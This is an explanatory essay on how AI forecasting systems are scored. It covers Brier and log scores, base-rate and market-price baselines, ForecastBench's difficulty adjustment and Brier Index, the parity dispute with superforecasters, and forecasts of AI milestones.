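Nel (2025) reached a harsher conclusion in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* Nel randomly sampled 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025, after the training cutoffs of the five leading models tested. The models read each question and its rules but could not search. Since 40% of the questions resolved yes, always forecasting 40% gives a Brier score of 0.24, always forecasting 50% gives 0.25, and always forecasting no gives 0.40.

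Only Claude Opus 4.5 beat the base-rate answer, with a skill score of 5.7%. The other four scored between −41% and −80%, and GPT-5.2, which used the most reasoning, came last. Its reported Brier score of 0.433 is even worse than that of always answering no. Nel concluded that the models were badly overconfident and that longer reasoning made this worse.

But most of those scores are probably wrong. The prompt asked for a yes or no, then for the model's confidence from 0 to 100 that the answer was yes, so a no should come with a number below 50. GPT-5.2 answered no 231 times and gave a number below 50 only once. It seems to have reported its confidence in whichever answer it gave, while the scoring treated that number as the probability of yes. A correct no at 95% confidence would then receive a penalty of 0.90 instead of 0.0025.

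Nel's tables support this reading. One lists GPT-5.2 as right only 34% of the time when it gave a number above 90, but that figure is actually the share of those questions that resolved yes. In another table, 28% of its answers at that level of confidence were wrong, so 72% were right.

The published averages are detailed enough to estimate what the scores would be if each number meant confidence in the stated answer:

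| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Reported Brier score | Estimated Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.227 | 0.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.339 | 0.22 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.347 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.433 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.346 | 0.26 |

On these estimates, two models beat the base-rate answer, one is about level with it and two do slightly worse. Rescoring the individual forecasts would give a definite answer. The overconfidence is real but milder than it looked. GPT-5.2's average confidence was 80%, and it was right 65% of the time. Always answering no would have been right 60% of the time.

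The same mix-up seems to affect at least one model in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026), which reports that GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of 25 geopolitical questions but had a Brier score of 0.40. A forecast scores at most 0.25 if it is on the right side of 50% and at most 1 if it is on the wrong side, so a forecaster who is right 88% of the time can't score worse than 0.34.

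### Early tests against 50%

Earlier researchers mostly asked whether a model could beat a constant forecast of 50%. In 2023, Philipp Schoenegger and Peter Park compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with people in a forecasting tournament and found that it did not do significantly better than that baseline.

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024), in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, then combined models by putting 31 questions from a Metaculus tournament to 12 of them, three times each, and taking the median of all the answers. The median scored 0.20, significantly better than the coin flip's 0.25 (p = 0.026) and close to the human crowd's 0.19. The coin flip was a reasonable baseline here because 14 of the 31 questions resolved yes, so always answering with the base rate would score 0.248 and always answering no would score 0.45.

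The 2023 result already looked out of date in this second test, where GPT-4 alone scored 0.15, the best of the 12 models. But with only 31 questions, luck may have strongly affected the models' ranking.

The ensemble's success has not carried over to every later set of questions. Douven asked 15 newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, about 94 Manifold questions that resolved after all their training cutoffs. Because 44 of the questions resolved yes, the base-rate answer gets a Brier score of 0.249. The median of the 15 models' forecasts scored 0.343 and the average scored 0.313. Each model by itself also did worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

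The models in the two studies had different information, so the results don't show that models got worse at forecasting between 2024 and 2026. In the earlier study, the models received background information and resolution rules within two days of each question opening, and three of them had internet access. In Douven's study, the models received a one-sentence statement and a date, and could not search.

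Douven also trained a logistic regression on 160 older questions to combine the 15 forecasts. It scored 0.241 on the new questions, barely better than the base-rate answer. It gave nine models negative weights, so a higher probability from any of them lowered the combined forecast. A neural network trained the same way scored 0.264, worse than the base-rate answer.

An even simpler formula, which uses only the difference between Gemini Pro's forecast and Claude Haiku's, scored 0.243. Douven sees this as evidence that the two models' errors complement each other. But the formula can't produce a probability below 27% or above 73%, and staying near 50% improved scores a lot on these questions. Answering 50% every time improves on the plain average of the models by 0.063, nearly as much as the formula's 0.070.

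### Models that can search

Search should help most where the outcome depends on recent news. Few tests report both a result without search and the share of questions that resolved yes, but two from 2026 come close.

*Hindcast* gave nine open-weight models an archive of Reddit posts written before each Polymarket question closed. Its 216 questions are almost evenly split between yes and no, so the base-rate answer scores 0.25 and always no 0.49. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, saved live search results for Polymarket and Kalshi questions in September 2026 and later showed them to five models. They don't give the yes share of the 144 questions they scored, but the base-rate answer can't score worse than 0.25 on any set. These are some of the results:

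| Test | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hindcast* | Qwen3-32B | 0.234 | 0.179 |
| *Hindcast* | Gemma-3-27B | 0.214 | 0.184 |
| *Hindcast* | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.256 | 0.318 |
| Tao and colleagues | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.266 | 0.208 |
| Tao and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.260 | 0.217 |
| Tao and colleagues | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.300 | 0.218 |
| Tao and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.258 | 0.220 |
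| Tao and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.279 | 0.244 |

In *Hindcast*, three of the nine models beat the base-rate answer without the archive, and six beat it with the archive. Access to the archive improved eight of the nine models' scores by 0.02 to 0.08. For comparison, the Claude models in Li and colleagues' study beat the base-rate answer by 0.024 to 0.033.

*Hindcast* probably overstates the usual benefit, because it includes only questions for which the archive contained strong evidence for what actually happened. Someone forecasting a new question can't know whether the available evidence points to the correct outcome.

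Tao and colleagues didn't select questions this way and still found gains of 0.035 to 0.082. Without search, all five models lost to the coin flip and therefore to the base-rate answer. All five beat the coin flip with search, but whether they also beat the base-rate answer depends on the share of questions that resolved yes, which is missing. GPT-5.6 Terra did if that share was between 32% and 68%, and Claude Sonnet 5 did only if it was between about 42% and 58%.

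Tests that run searches after the event can exaggerate the gains much more. For 60 of the questions, Tao and colleagues repeated their searches after the outcome was known, limiting them to pages published before the forecast date where the search tool allowed it. Gemini scored 0.080 with one tool's filtered results, compared with 0.224 with the results saved from the original searches. The filters had let through pages with later information, such as final scores.

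In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, Lu (2025) gave 12 models summaries of news articles about Metaculus questions. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.135 on the main set of 334 questions. Lu collected the news for these questions afterwards, using a date filter, so some articles may have leaked the answers. But o3 scored 0.138 on another 130 questions, for which Lu had saved the news on the day each question opened, so leaks don't seem to have helped it much.

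Lu doesn't report the share of questions that resolved yes either, but o3's score of 0.135 beats the base-rate answer unless that share was below 16% or above 84%, which would be very unusual for Metaculus. If the share was 34%, the figure Grilo found across the site, the base-rate answer scores 0.224 and o3's skill score is about 40%. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.274 with the same news, which is worse than the base-rate answer whatever the share was.

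*rTaste* (2026) is one of the few recent tests to report a base-rate score, though its questions are about research results. AI agents built on models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 read a paper, designed an experiment and forecast events they had registered beforehand. For each paper, the baseline took its event rate from the experiments on the other six papers, so it used no hindsight about that paper. The agents scored 0.192 and the baseline scored 0.240, which gives the agents a skill score of 20%.

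The agents' reading and search did not measurably improve their forecasts. Outside model judges that saw only the original paper and the registrations forecast about as well as the agents, with a difference of 0.006 and an uncertainty range that includes zero. The average of six judges' probabilities scored 0.179, better than the agents.

### Gains from leaning towards no

A model can improve its score on a no-heavy set by lowering its forecasts across the board, without getting any better at telling questions apart. Suppose two models both mark 70% of the questions that will resolve yes as promising, and also 30% of those that will resolve no. Model A gives 70% to the promising questions and 30% to the rest. Model B marks exactly the same questions but gives 50% and 15%. Here is how they score on 100 questions:

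| Forecasts | 30 of 100 resolve yes | 50 of 100 resolve yes |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (70% or 30%) | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| Model B (50% or 15%) | 0.181 | 0.241 |
| Base-rate answer | 0.210 | 0.250 |
| Always no | 0.300 | 0.500 |

On the no-heavy set, Model A only ties with the base-rate answer, while Model B beats it by 0.029, about as much as the Claude models did. On the balanced set, Model A is well ahead. The two models are equally good at picking out events that happen, since their discrimination is identical. Model B does better on the no-heavy set because it has lower calibration error when most questions resolve no.

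There is a simple formula for the effect of lowering every forecast by the same amount, as long as none would fall below zero. If the average forecast is m, the yes share is b and the reduction is d, the change in the Brier score is

d² − 2d(m − b)

Lowering every forecast by d improves the average Brier score if d is less than twice the gap between the average forecast, m, and the share of questions that resolved yes, b. The best d is the gap itself, which improves the score by (m − b)². The 12 models in Schoenegger and colleagues' study gave an average forecast of 57% on questions of which 45% resolved yes. Lowering their forecasts by 12 points would have improved their average Brier score by about 0.015.

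Knowing that most questions resolve no is useful, so a model that leans toward no by about the right amount deserves some credit. But if it can't discriminate between questions that will resolve yes and those that will resolve no, it can at best equal the base-rate answer. The Claude models' results in Li and colleagues' study therefore can't come from a lean alone. For Claude Opus, the discrimination term of Murphy's decomposition was almost three times the calibration error.

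It is hard to tell how much of the difference between two models comes from a tendency towards high or low forecasts. Opus 4.6 beat the base-rate answer by 0.024 on Li and colleagues' Polymarket questions but lost to it by 0.034 on Douven's full set of 208 Manifold questions, about half of which resolved yes. A tendency towards low forecasts could explain part of that reversal, but so could the different questions and prompts. Neither study reports the model's average forecast.

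Defaulting to a low probability can also be more accurate than doing research. Nearly all the entertainment questions in *Hindcast* are about whether a particular song will be number one on the Billboard chart that week, and nearly all resolve no. Models without the Reddit archive stayed near that base rate and were usually right. When they had the archive, they found fans' excitement about upcoming songs and treated it as evidence for yes. Across eight models, reading Reddit changed answers on entertainment questions from right to wrong 31 more times than from wrong to right.

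Karkar and Chopra describe the same mistake on a by-date question about whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. Without news, a model answered no with 85% confidence. After reading headlines about a possible increase, it switched to yes with 65% confidence, but the question resolved no.

Leaning towards no is riskier when a question set leaves out the questions that were very likely to resolve no. Tao and colleagues left out every market priced below 10% or above 90%. Claude Sonnet 5 still gave some of the remaining questions a probability of around 5%, and 38% of those resolved yes. Its overconfidence in these low forecasts was the main reason it finished last.

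## What AI forecasting leaderboards count as zero

ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, compares its entrants with a constant answer of 50%. This is a low bar, because most entrants can see a market price before they forecast on half the questions. An entrant could copy that price without considering the question and still score far better than the constant answer.

### How ForecastBench scores a forecast

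ForecastBench publishes 500 questions every two weeks. Half are market questions from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, such as whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from templates and public data. They ask, for example, whether a share price or a temperature will be higher on a certain date than it is now. A dataset question can have up to eight deadlines, from a week to ten years away. The two halves count equally towards the overall score.

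As Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, the benchmark picks its questions ten days before forecasts are due. AI teams get the list on the due date and have 24 hours to answer. For each market question, the list includes the market price from the day the question was picked. Entrants on the tournament leaderboard can use this price and any tools they like, while models on the baseline leaderboard must forecast without the price or tools.

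Entrants answer different questions, because new models keep arriving and the superforecasters took part only once, in July 2024. ForecastBench therefore adjusts scores for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains the adjustment using the benchmark's code. A market question's difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the due date. ForecastBench subtracts this from the forecaster's squared error, averages the differences, and adds back the average difficulty of all market questions, which was 0.077 in August 2026.

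On the 57 resolved market questions from 2024, the superforecasters' Brier score is 0.083 and the market price's is 0.100. The difference is −0.017, and adding 0.077 gives an adjusted score of 0.060. Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench estimates each question's difficulty with a regression that also estimates each forecaster's skill.

The choice of reference matters a lot on those 57 questions. The superforecasters' error was 67% lower than the coin flip's but only 17% lower than the market price's.

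### The score for submitting nothing

Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, explain what happens when a model fails to answer. On a dataset question, the benchmark fills in 50%. On a market question, it fills in the market's forecast on the due date, so that nobody gains an advantage just by scraping the market websites. (Dominus writes that missing forecasts count as 50%, so the rule for market questions may have changed.)

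Karger and colleagues also scored an "Imputed Forecaster", which consists entirely of these filled-in values. Here are its Brier scores on the questions that people answered too:

| Forecaster | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| General public (median) | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |
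| Imputed Forecaster | 0.250 | 0.073 | 0.162 |

On market questions, an entrant that submitted nothing would have tied with the superforecasters and beaten Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is partly an artifact of how Karger and colleagues scored unresolved market questions. They compared forecasts with the latest market forecast, so a copy of an earlier market forecast got a nearly perfect score until the question resolved.

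The Imputed Forecaster is the only fixed reference on the paper's leaderboards, which list the top 50 entries and don't include a forecaster that always answers no. On the larger set of questions, given only to models, the Imputed Forecaster ranked 17th with a score of 0.149.

In the first version of ForecastBench, half of the models' questions combined two events and asked for four probabilities: that both happen, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. Exactly one of the four is always true, so a constant 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875. These combinations made up about four fifths of the models' forecasts on dataset questions, so answering 25% to them and 50% to the other dataset questions would have scored about 0.20. Karger and colleagues tried three ways of combining the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and all three did worse, scoring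 0.242 to 0.244.

### Progress measured from 0.25

In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported adjusted Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. To explain the size of the gap, the paper compared both scores with 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question. The superforecasters' score was 68% lower than that baseline, and GPT-4.5's was 60% lower.

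A forecaster who knew some base rates or could see some prices would score better than 0.25. The Imputed Forecaster's 0.149 suggests 0.15 as an alternative, though only as an illustration, because that score has no difficulty adjustment:

| Forecaster | Adjusted Brier score | Error removed, from 0.25 | Error removed, from 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.131 | 48% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 0.101 | 60% | 33% |
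| Superforecasters | 0.081 | 68% | 46% |

GPT-4.5 looks like a modest improvement on GPT-4 and almost as good as the superforecasters when measured from a baseline of 0.25. If the baseline is 0.15 instead, GPT-4.5 removes more than twice as much error as GPT-4 but looks further behind the superforecasters. The three rank in the same order with both baselines.

### The Brier Index

ForecastBench changed its main score in March 2026. The new one, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduce in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, is

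Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Higher is better. A perfect forecaster scores 100, the coin flip scores 50, and someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 0. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, describes 50 as the score for an uninformed guess. But a person can be uninformed about every question and still know that most of them resolve no. Without any adjustment for difficulty, the constants score as follows:

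| Share resolving yes | Always no | Coin flip | Base-rate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 50 | 90 |
| 10% | 68 | 50 | 70 |
| 25% | 50 | 50 | 57 |
| 34% | 42 | 50 | 53 |
| 50% | 29 | 50 | 50 |

The superforecasters' overall score of 70.6 in March 2026 isn't comparable with the 68 for always answering no on a set where 10% of questions resolve yes, because only the first includes the difficulty adjustment. Suppose the 10% set consists of easy market questions, on which the market price has a Brier score of 0.03. The adjusted Brier score for always no is then 0.10 − 0.03 + 0.077 = 0.147, and its index falls from 68 to 62. The coin flip's index falls from 50 to about 46 on the same questions, so it scores 50 on the adjusted scale only if its questions are of average difficulty.

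Kučinskas and colleagues first wrote that the Brier Index is strictly proper, then withdrew the claim after two readers objected. The index uses the square root of the Brier score, which for a single question is the distance between the forecast and the outcome. Any score based on that distance rewards forecasters for giving more extreme probabilities than they believe.

The problem almost disappears if the benchmark averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, as ForecastBench does. With ten independent questions, the forecast with the best expected score is very close to what the forecaster actually believes. If ForecastBench instead calculated an index for each question and averaged those, always answering no would score 90 on the earlier example of 100 questions with ten yeses. The calibrated forecaster who found eight of the ten events would score 86.5, and the base-rate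 answer would score 82.

### Copying the market price

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 did better on market questions than every other model, including several newer ones. Bastani and colleagues found that it did so by staying close to the market prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It gave exactly the market price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation was half a percentage point.

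Copying is a much stronger trivial strategy than any constant, because the price changes from question to question and is usually close to the right answer. According to Dominus, about half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%. These are the scores on market questions in August 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own models, without the price | 51.5 |
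| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price from the prompt | 70.9 |
| Market price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Giving the models the market price improved their scores by about 16 points, but submitting that price unchanged would have added almost three more. Without the price, they barely beat a constant forecast of 50%, and always forecasting the base rate would probably have beaten them if fewer than about 38% of the questions resolved yes.

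Dominus then tested 527 entries that each had at least 50 resolved market questions. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better.

Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price they were shown, which is a little harsh. The test uses ForecastBench's adjusted scores, which compare each entry with the price on the due date, ten days later. On the 3,175 questions for which Dominus has both prices, the later one has a Brier score of 0.077 and the earlier one 0.084. Comparing published leaderboard scores with the earlier price gives a milder result, with 204 of 273 entries (75%) doing no better than copying it.

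Without the correction, two entries beat the price: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Dominus argues that leaving out the correction is fair for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That argument is good for the superforecasters, who have been the human reference since 2024, but weaker for Cassi's system. The best of several hundred entries will often look better than it is, and the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi's system because it ranked so high on market questions. Most of the results behind that ranking must also be in Dominus's test.

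The score for copying the due-date price also changes over time. In April 2026, the price scored 76.3 on the index and the superforecasters scored 80.3. By August these scores had fallen to 72.3 and 75.6, though the superforecasters had made no new forecasts and their lead over the price on their own questions was still 0.017. The scores fell because the average difficulty of all market questions, which goes into everyone's score, rose by 37%. A new model's August index therefore can't be compared directly with the superforecasters' April index.

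### The parity dispute

The claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. Cassi's system came closest to the superforecasters overall, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. As recently as March, the projected date of parity, based on a straight line through the best models' scores, was May 2027.

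Cassi's system was the first named entrant to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute wrote that the results are more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters than with AI beating them, because the uncertainty ranges overlap so much.

Good Judgment replied eight days later in *Not So Fast*. It sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are good. The institute is comparing human forecasts from July 2024 with forecasts by AI systems that keep improving. The two groups share no recent questions, so the comparison depends entirely on the difficulty adjustment. Good Judgment's complaint that the superforecasters worked mostly alone is only partly right, since Karger and colleagues let them see and discuss each other's forecasts for about half of the nine days. But each question had only about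 eight forecasters, and Good Judgment normally uses at least 16.

Good Judgment's other main objection is that nobody had checked whether the top systems were forecasting or just copying market prices. Dominus's figures, published a month later, partly answer this. Cassi scores about four points higher than even the due-date price, so it can't just be copying. The superforecasters also had the price, and one of them wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right. Both Cassi and the superforecasters may have started from the price and improved on it.

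Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers, so a tie is unsurprising. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when they gave a rate cut a 100% chance and the market gave it a little over 90%. The cut happened, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score on that question by only 0.0064.

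Some earlier claims of parity with superforecasters used only dataset questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, gives the example of ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which excludes market questions. Four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March, but only one still was in mid-April.

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Fresh human forecasts would remove the two-year gap, but the market price would still be the harder reference to beat on half the questions.

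### Whether models add anything to the price

*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) provides the best evidence that a language-model system can beat the market price. Its system, BLF, keeps a probability and a written summary of the evidence for and against, and revises both after each search or other step, up to ten times. It repeats this process five times for each question, averages the results and corrects them for past bias.

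Kevin Murphy tested BLF on 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025. The reference used no language model. It repeated the market price on market questions, and on dataset questions it gave the base rate for that source and type of question. These are Brier Index scores without a difficulty adjustment:

| Forecaster | Market questions | Dataset questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
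| Price or base rate, no model | 81.5 | 58.3 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5, without search | 80.4 | 60.1 | 70.2 |
| Cassi's system | 82.0 | 59.6 | 70.8 |
| BLF | 85.2 | 62.4 | 73.8 |

Only BLF beat the price significantly on market questions. Converted back to Brier scores, the results are 0.022 for BLF and 0.034 for the price, so BLF removed about 36% of the price's error. An uncalibrated version of BLF scored 77.1 on market questions without access to prices, which is worse than the price alone, and 84.2 with the price. Since combining BLF with the price beat using either one alone, BLF must have found some information that the price had missed.

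The scores on dataset questions are a reason not to use a coin flip as the reference. A forecast based on how often each type of question resolves yes scored 58.3 on them, and Cassi's system was not significantly better. Overall, a reference that used no model scored 69.9, less than a point behind Cassi's system.

BLF's result comes from a backtest: Kevin Murphy ran the system after the questions had resolved and tried to block later information. His audit put the remaining leaks at 1.5%. When he deliberately let the system search past the forecast date, its score on market questions rose to 91.1, so leaks would matter if he missed many. He also reports a difficulty-adjusted score of 71.0, against 70.9 for the superforecasters, but warns that the questions and dates were different.

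A much larger study, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), used 370,972 market forecasts from 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It predicted outcomes from the market price alone, then from the price and a model's forecast together, and measured how much the log score improved. The average improvement for the models was about 0.001, with no upward trend from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5. For 23 superforecasters it was about 0.09, but this figure is much less certain because it comes from one round and 56 questions. Vaticinus Research also develops its own forecasting systems.

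These results may not conflict, because most of the forecasts in the larger study came from general models with simple prompts, while BLF runs repeated searches. Vaticinus Research found slightly better results for outside teams' research systems, but considers those results too fragile to rely on.

If all entrants answer the same questions, publishing each one's lead over the market price would not change the ranking, because each entrant's Brier score is subtracted from the same number, the price's own Brier score. As Vaticinus Research points out, the top entry could still be the one that copied the price best. The leads would, however, show which entries scored worse than the price.

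### Metaculus's two zeros

Metaculus uses log scores, and its two main scores have different zeros. The baseline score for a yes/no question is

baseline score = 100 × log₂(p / 0.5)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% always scores 0, and certainty in the right answer scores 100. The peer score compares a forecaster with the others on the same question:

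peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln p for the other forecasters)

A forecaster who does as well as the average of the others gets a peer score of 0. Suppose 10% of questions resolve yes and every forecaster always answers 10%. Each would average 53 on the baseline score and 0 on the peer score without reading any of the questions. A forecaster who always answered 1% against them would average 32 on the baseline score and −14 on the peer score.

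A positive peer score is less impressive when the other forecasters are weak. In the spring 2026 round of FutureEval, Metaculus's tournament series for AI forecasters, the winning bot averaged 18.9 points per question against 172 other bots, some of them very basic. To compare the best bots with people, Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten leading bots and scored the result directly against a team of ten professional forecasters, with zero meaning a tie.

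The bots averaged −1.25 on 99 questions, with an uncertainty range from −4.87 to 2.37. On yes/no questions, a score of −1.25 means the bots gave the outcome that occurred about 1% less probability, in relative terms, than the professionals did. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots had averaged −20.03, or about 18% less. In the spring round, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots had larger winning margins. Nine of the ten professionals individually finished ahead of every bot.

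Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots, so the bots couldn't copy them. But neither team had to beat a constant answer, so a head-to-head score near zero could mean either that both teams were excellent or that both were giving the base rate. Metaculus also tells its own bots about the lean towards no, in a prompt that includes the words "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome".

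Bots that take this advice too far can lose heavily under the log score. If the other forecasters all say 5%, a bot that says 1% gains 4 points when the event doesn't happen and loses 161 when it does. One event that happens therefore cancels the gains from about 39 that don't.

A bot can easily make such a mistake by misreading a question or relying on old news, so many developers set a minimum and a maximum for its forecasts. Among prizewinners in the fall 2025 tournament, 38% did, and they tended to score higher than the winners who didn't. The limits may not fully explain the difference, since developers who add them are probably careful about other things too.

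## Always no on AI milestones

Suppose that AI systems reach some milestone in the middle of 2027. If somebody asks every January from 2020 onwards whether it will happen by the end of that year, the first seven questions resolve no and the eighth resolves yes. Always no is right on seven of the eight and has a Brier score of 0.125. If somebody instead writes eleven questions in January 2020, with deadlines at the end of each year from 2020 to 2030, seven resolve no and four resolve yes. Always no then scores 4/11, or 0.364, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% on every question.

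The gap between the two ways of asking depends on when the milestone arrives:

| Year of the milestone | Number of yearly questions | Always no, yearly questions | Always no, eleven deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.909 |
| 2024 | 5 | 0.200 | 0.636 |
| 2027 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.364 |
| 2030 | 11 | 0.091 | 0.091 |

The yearly questions stop once the milestone arrives, so exactly one resolves yes, and each extra year of waiting adds another no.

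The questions within each set, eight in one and eleven in the other, are not independent tests of a forecaster. A single date determines the answers to all eleven deadline questions, so they can resolve in only twelve combinations of yes and no, compared with 2,048 for eleven independent questions. Yearly questions contain a little more information, since each year without the milestone is new evidence about how fast the field is moving. Even so, somebody who wrongly believes that the milestone is impossible gets seven right answers in a row from that one belief.

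Averaging scores within each milestone before averaging across milestones would stop one event from counting many times. The milestones would still not be independent, because one new model can pass thresholds in mathematics, coding and computer use in the same week.

Forecasting sites ask questions this way. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* collects forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold. In June 2026, it had 14 entries on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, will exist before a given year. The years run from 2028 to 2046 and the probabilities from 32% to 84%. Always no gets three of the 14 right if AGI arrives in 2034 and all 14 right if it arrives in 2047.

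A few months can make the same difference. Metaculus's *Will a large language model (LLM) solve ≥ 40% of FrontierMath questions* (2025) concerned a set of extremely hard mathematics problems and had a deadline in mid-May 2025. Its 14 forecasters gave an 18% chance, and it resolved no. The best score had reached 40.7% by the end of the year, so the question would have resolved yes with a December deadline, but no if the threshold had also been 41%.

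### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and domain experts in 2022. So far, 38 of its 172 questions have resolved. The institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to four AI results that happened. One was gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The others were the scores that language models reached on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

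| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Squared error, superforecasters | Squared error, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Always no has a squared error of 1 on all four, the worst score, and the superforecasters do only slightly better. The coin flip has the best score, 0.25. The order is the same under the log score: 0.69 for the coin flip, 1.55 for the experts, 2.60 for the superforecasters and 4.61 for a constant forecast of 1%.

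This comparison is unfair, though. For the three benchmarks, participants forecast a score rather than answering yes or no, and the table uses the scores that models eventually reached as thresholds. Questions with such thresholds always resolve yes, so always answering no could only score 1. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected squared error of 0.333, worse than the coin flip's 0.25, because the probability they had given to a result at least as high as the actual one would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%.

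Where the results fell within the forecasts is more informative. All three benchmark scores landed in the top quarter of the superforecasters' probability distributions, assuming the percentages are probabilities of scoring at least that high. For a calibrated forecaster, that would happen once in 64 times if the benchmarks were independent. The same models took all three tests, so the benchmarks aren't independent and the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. But the superforecasters also missed the olympiad result, and the experts were closer on all four.

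The institute's account lists no case of AI models missing a threshold that forecasters expected them to reach. The disappointments it names are in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of CO₂ from the air that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

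Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters did not beat a "no-change" algorithm, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The group's median forecast did somewhat better than no change, though the evidence for this is weak. The no-change algorithm, which is very close to always answering no, was therefore competitive with the forecasters across the tournament, but it failed on the AI questions. The next big batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

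*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar pattern in forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

### Metaculus's AI questions up to 2021

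A few years earlier, forecasters had made the opposite mistake. By 2021, Metaculus had resolved 41 yes/no questions on whether some AI development would happen by a certain date. Eleven did. (This count reverses three questions that asked whether something would *not* happen.) A quarter of the way through each question's life, the crowd's probabilities implied that 17 or 18 would happen. If those probabilities had been right and the questions independent, the chance of 11 or fewer would have been only 2.5%.

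| Forecast | Brier score on the 41 questions |
|---|---|
| Base-rate answer (27%) | 0.196 |
| Crowd | 0.203 |
| Coin flip | 0.250 |
| Always no | 0.268 |

The crowd beat always no and the coin flip but narrowly lost to the base-rate answer. Its forecasts averaged about 43%, which was 16 points too high. Subtracting 16 points from every forecast would have improved its score from 0.2027 to 0.178 or slightly less, so the crowd knew something about which developments were likelier. Its overall score did not reveal that its forecasts were too high, because a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right would have expected almost the same score, 0.2032, from those forecasts.

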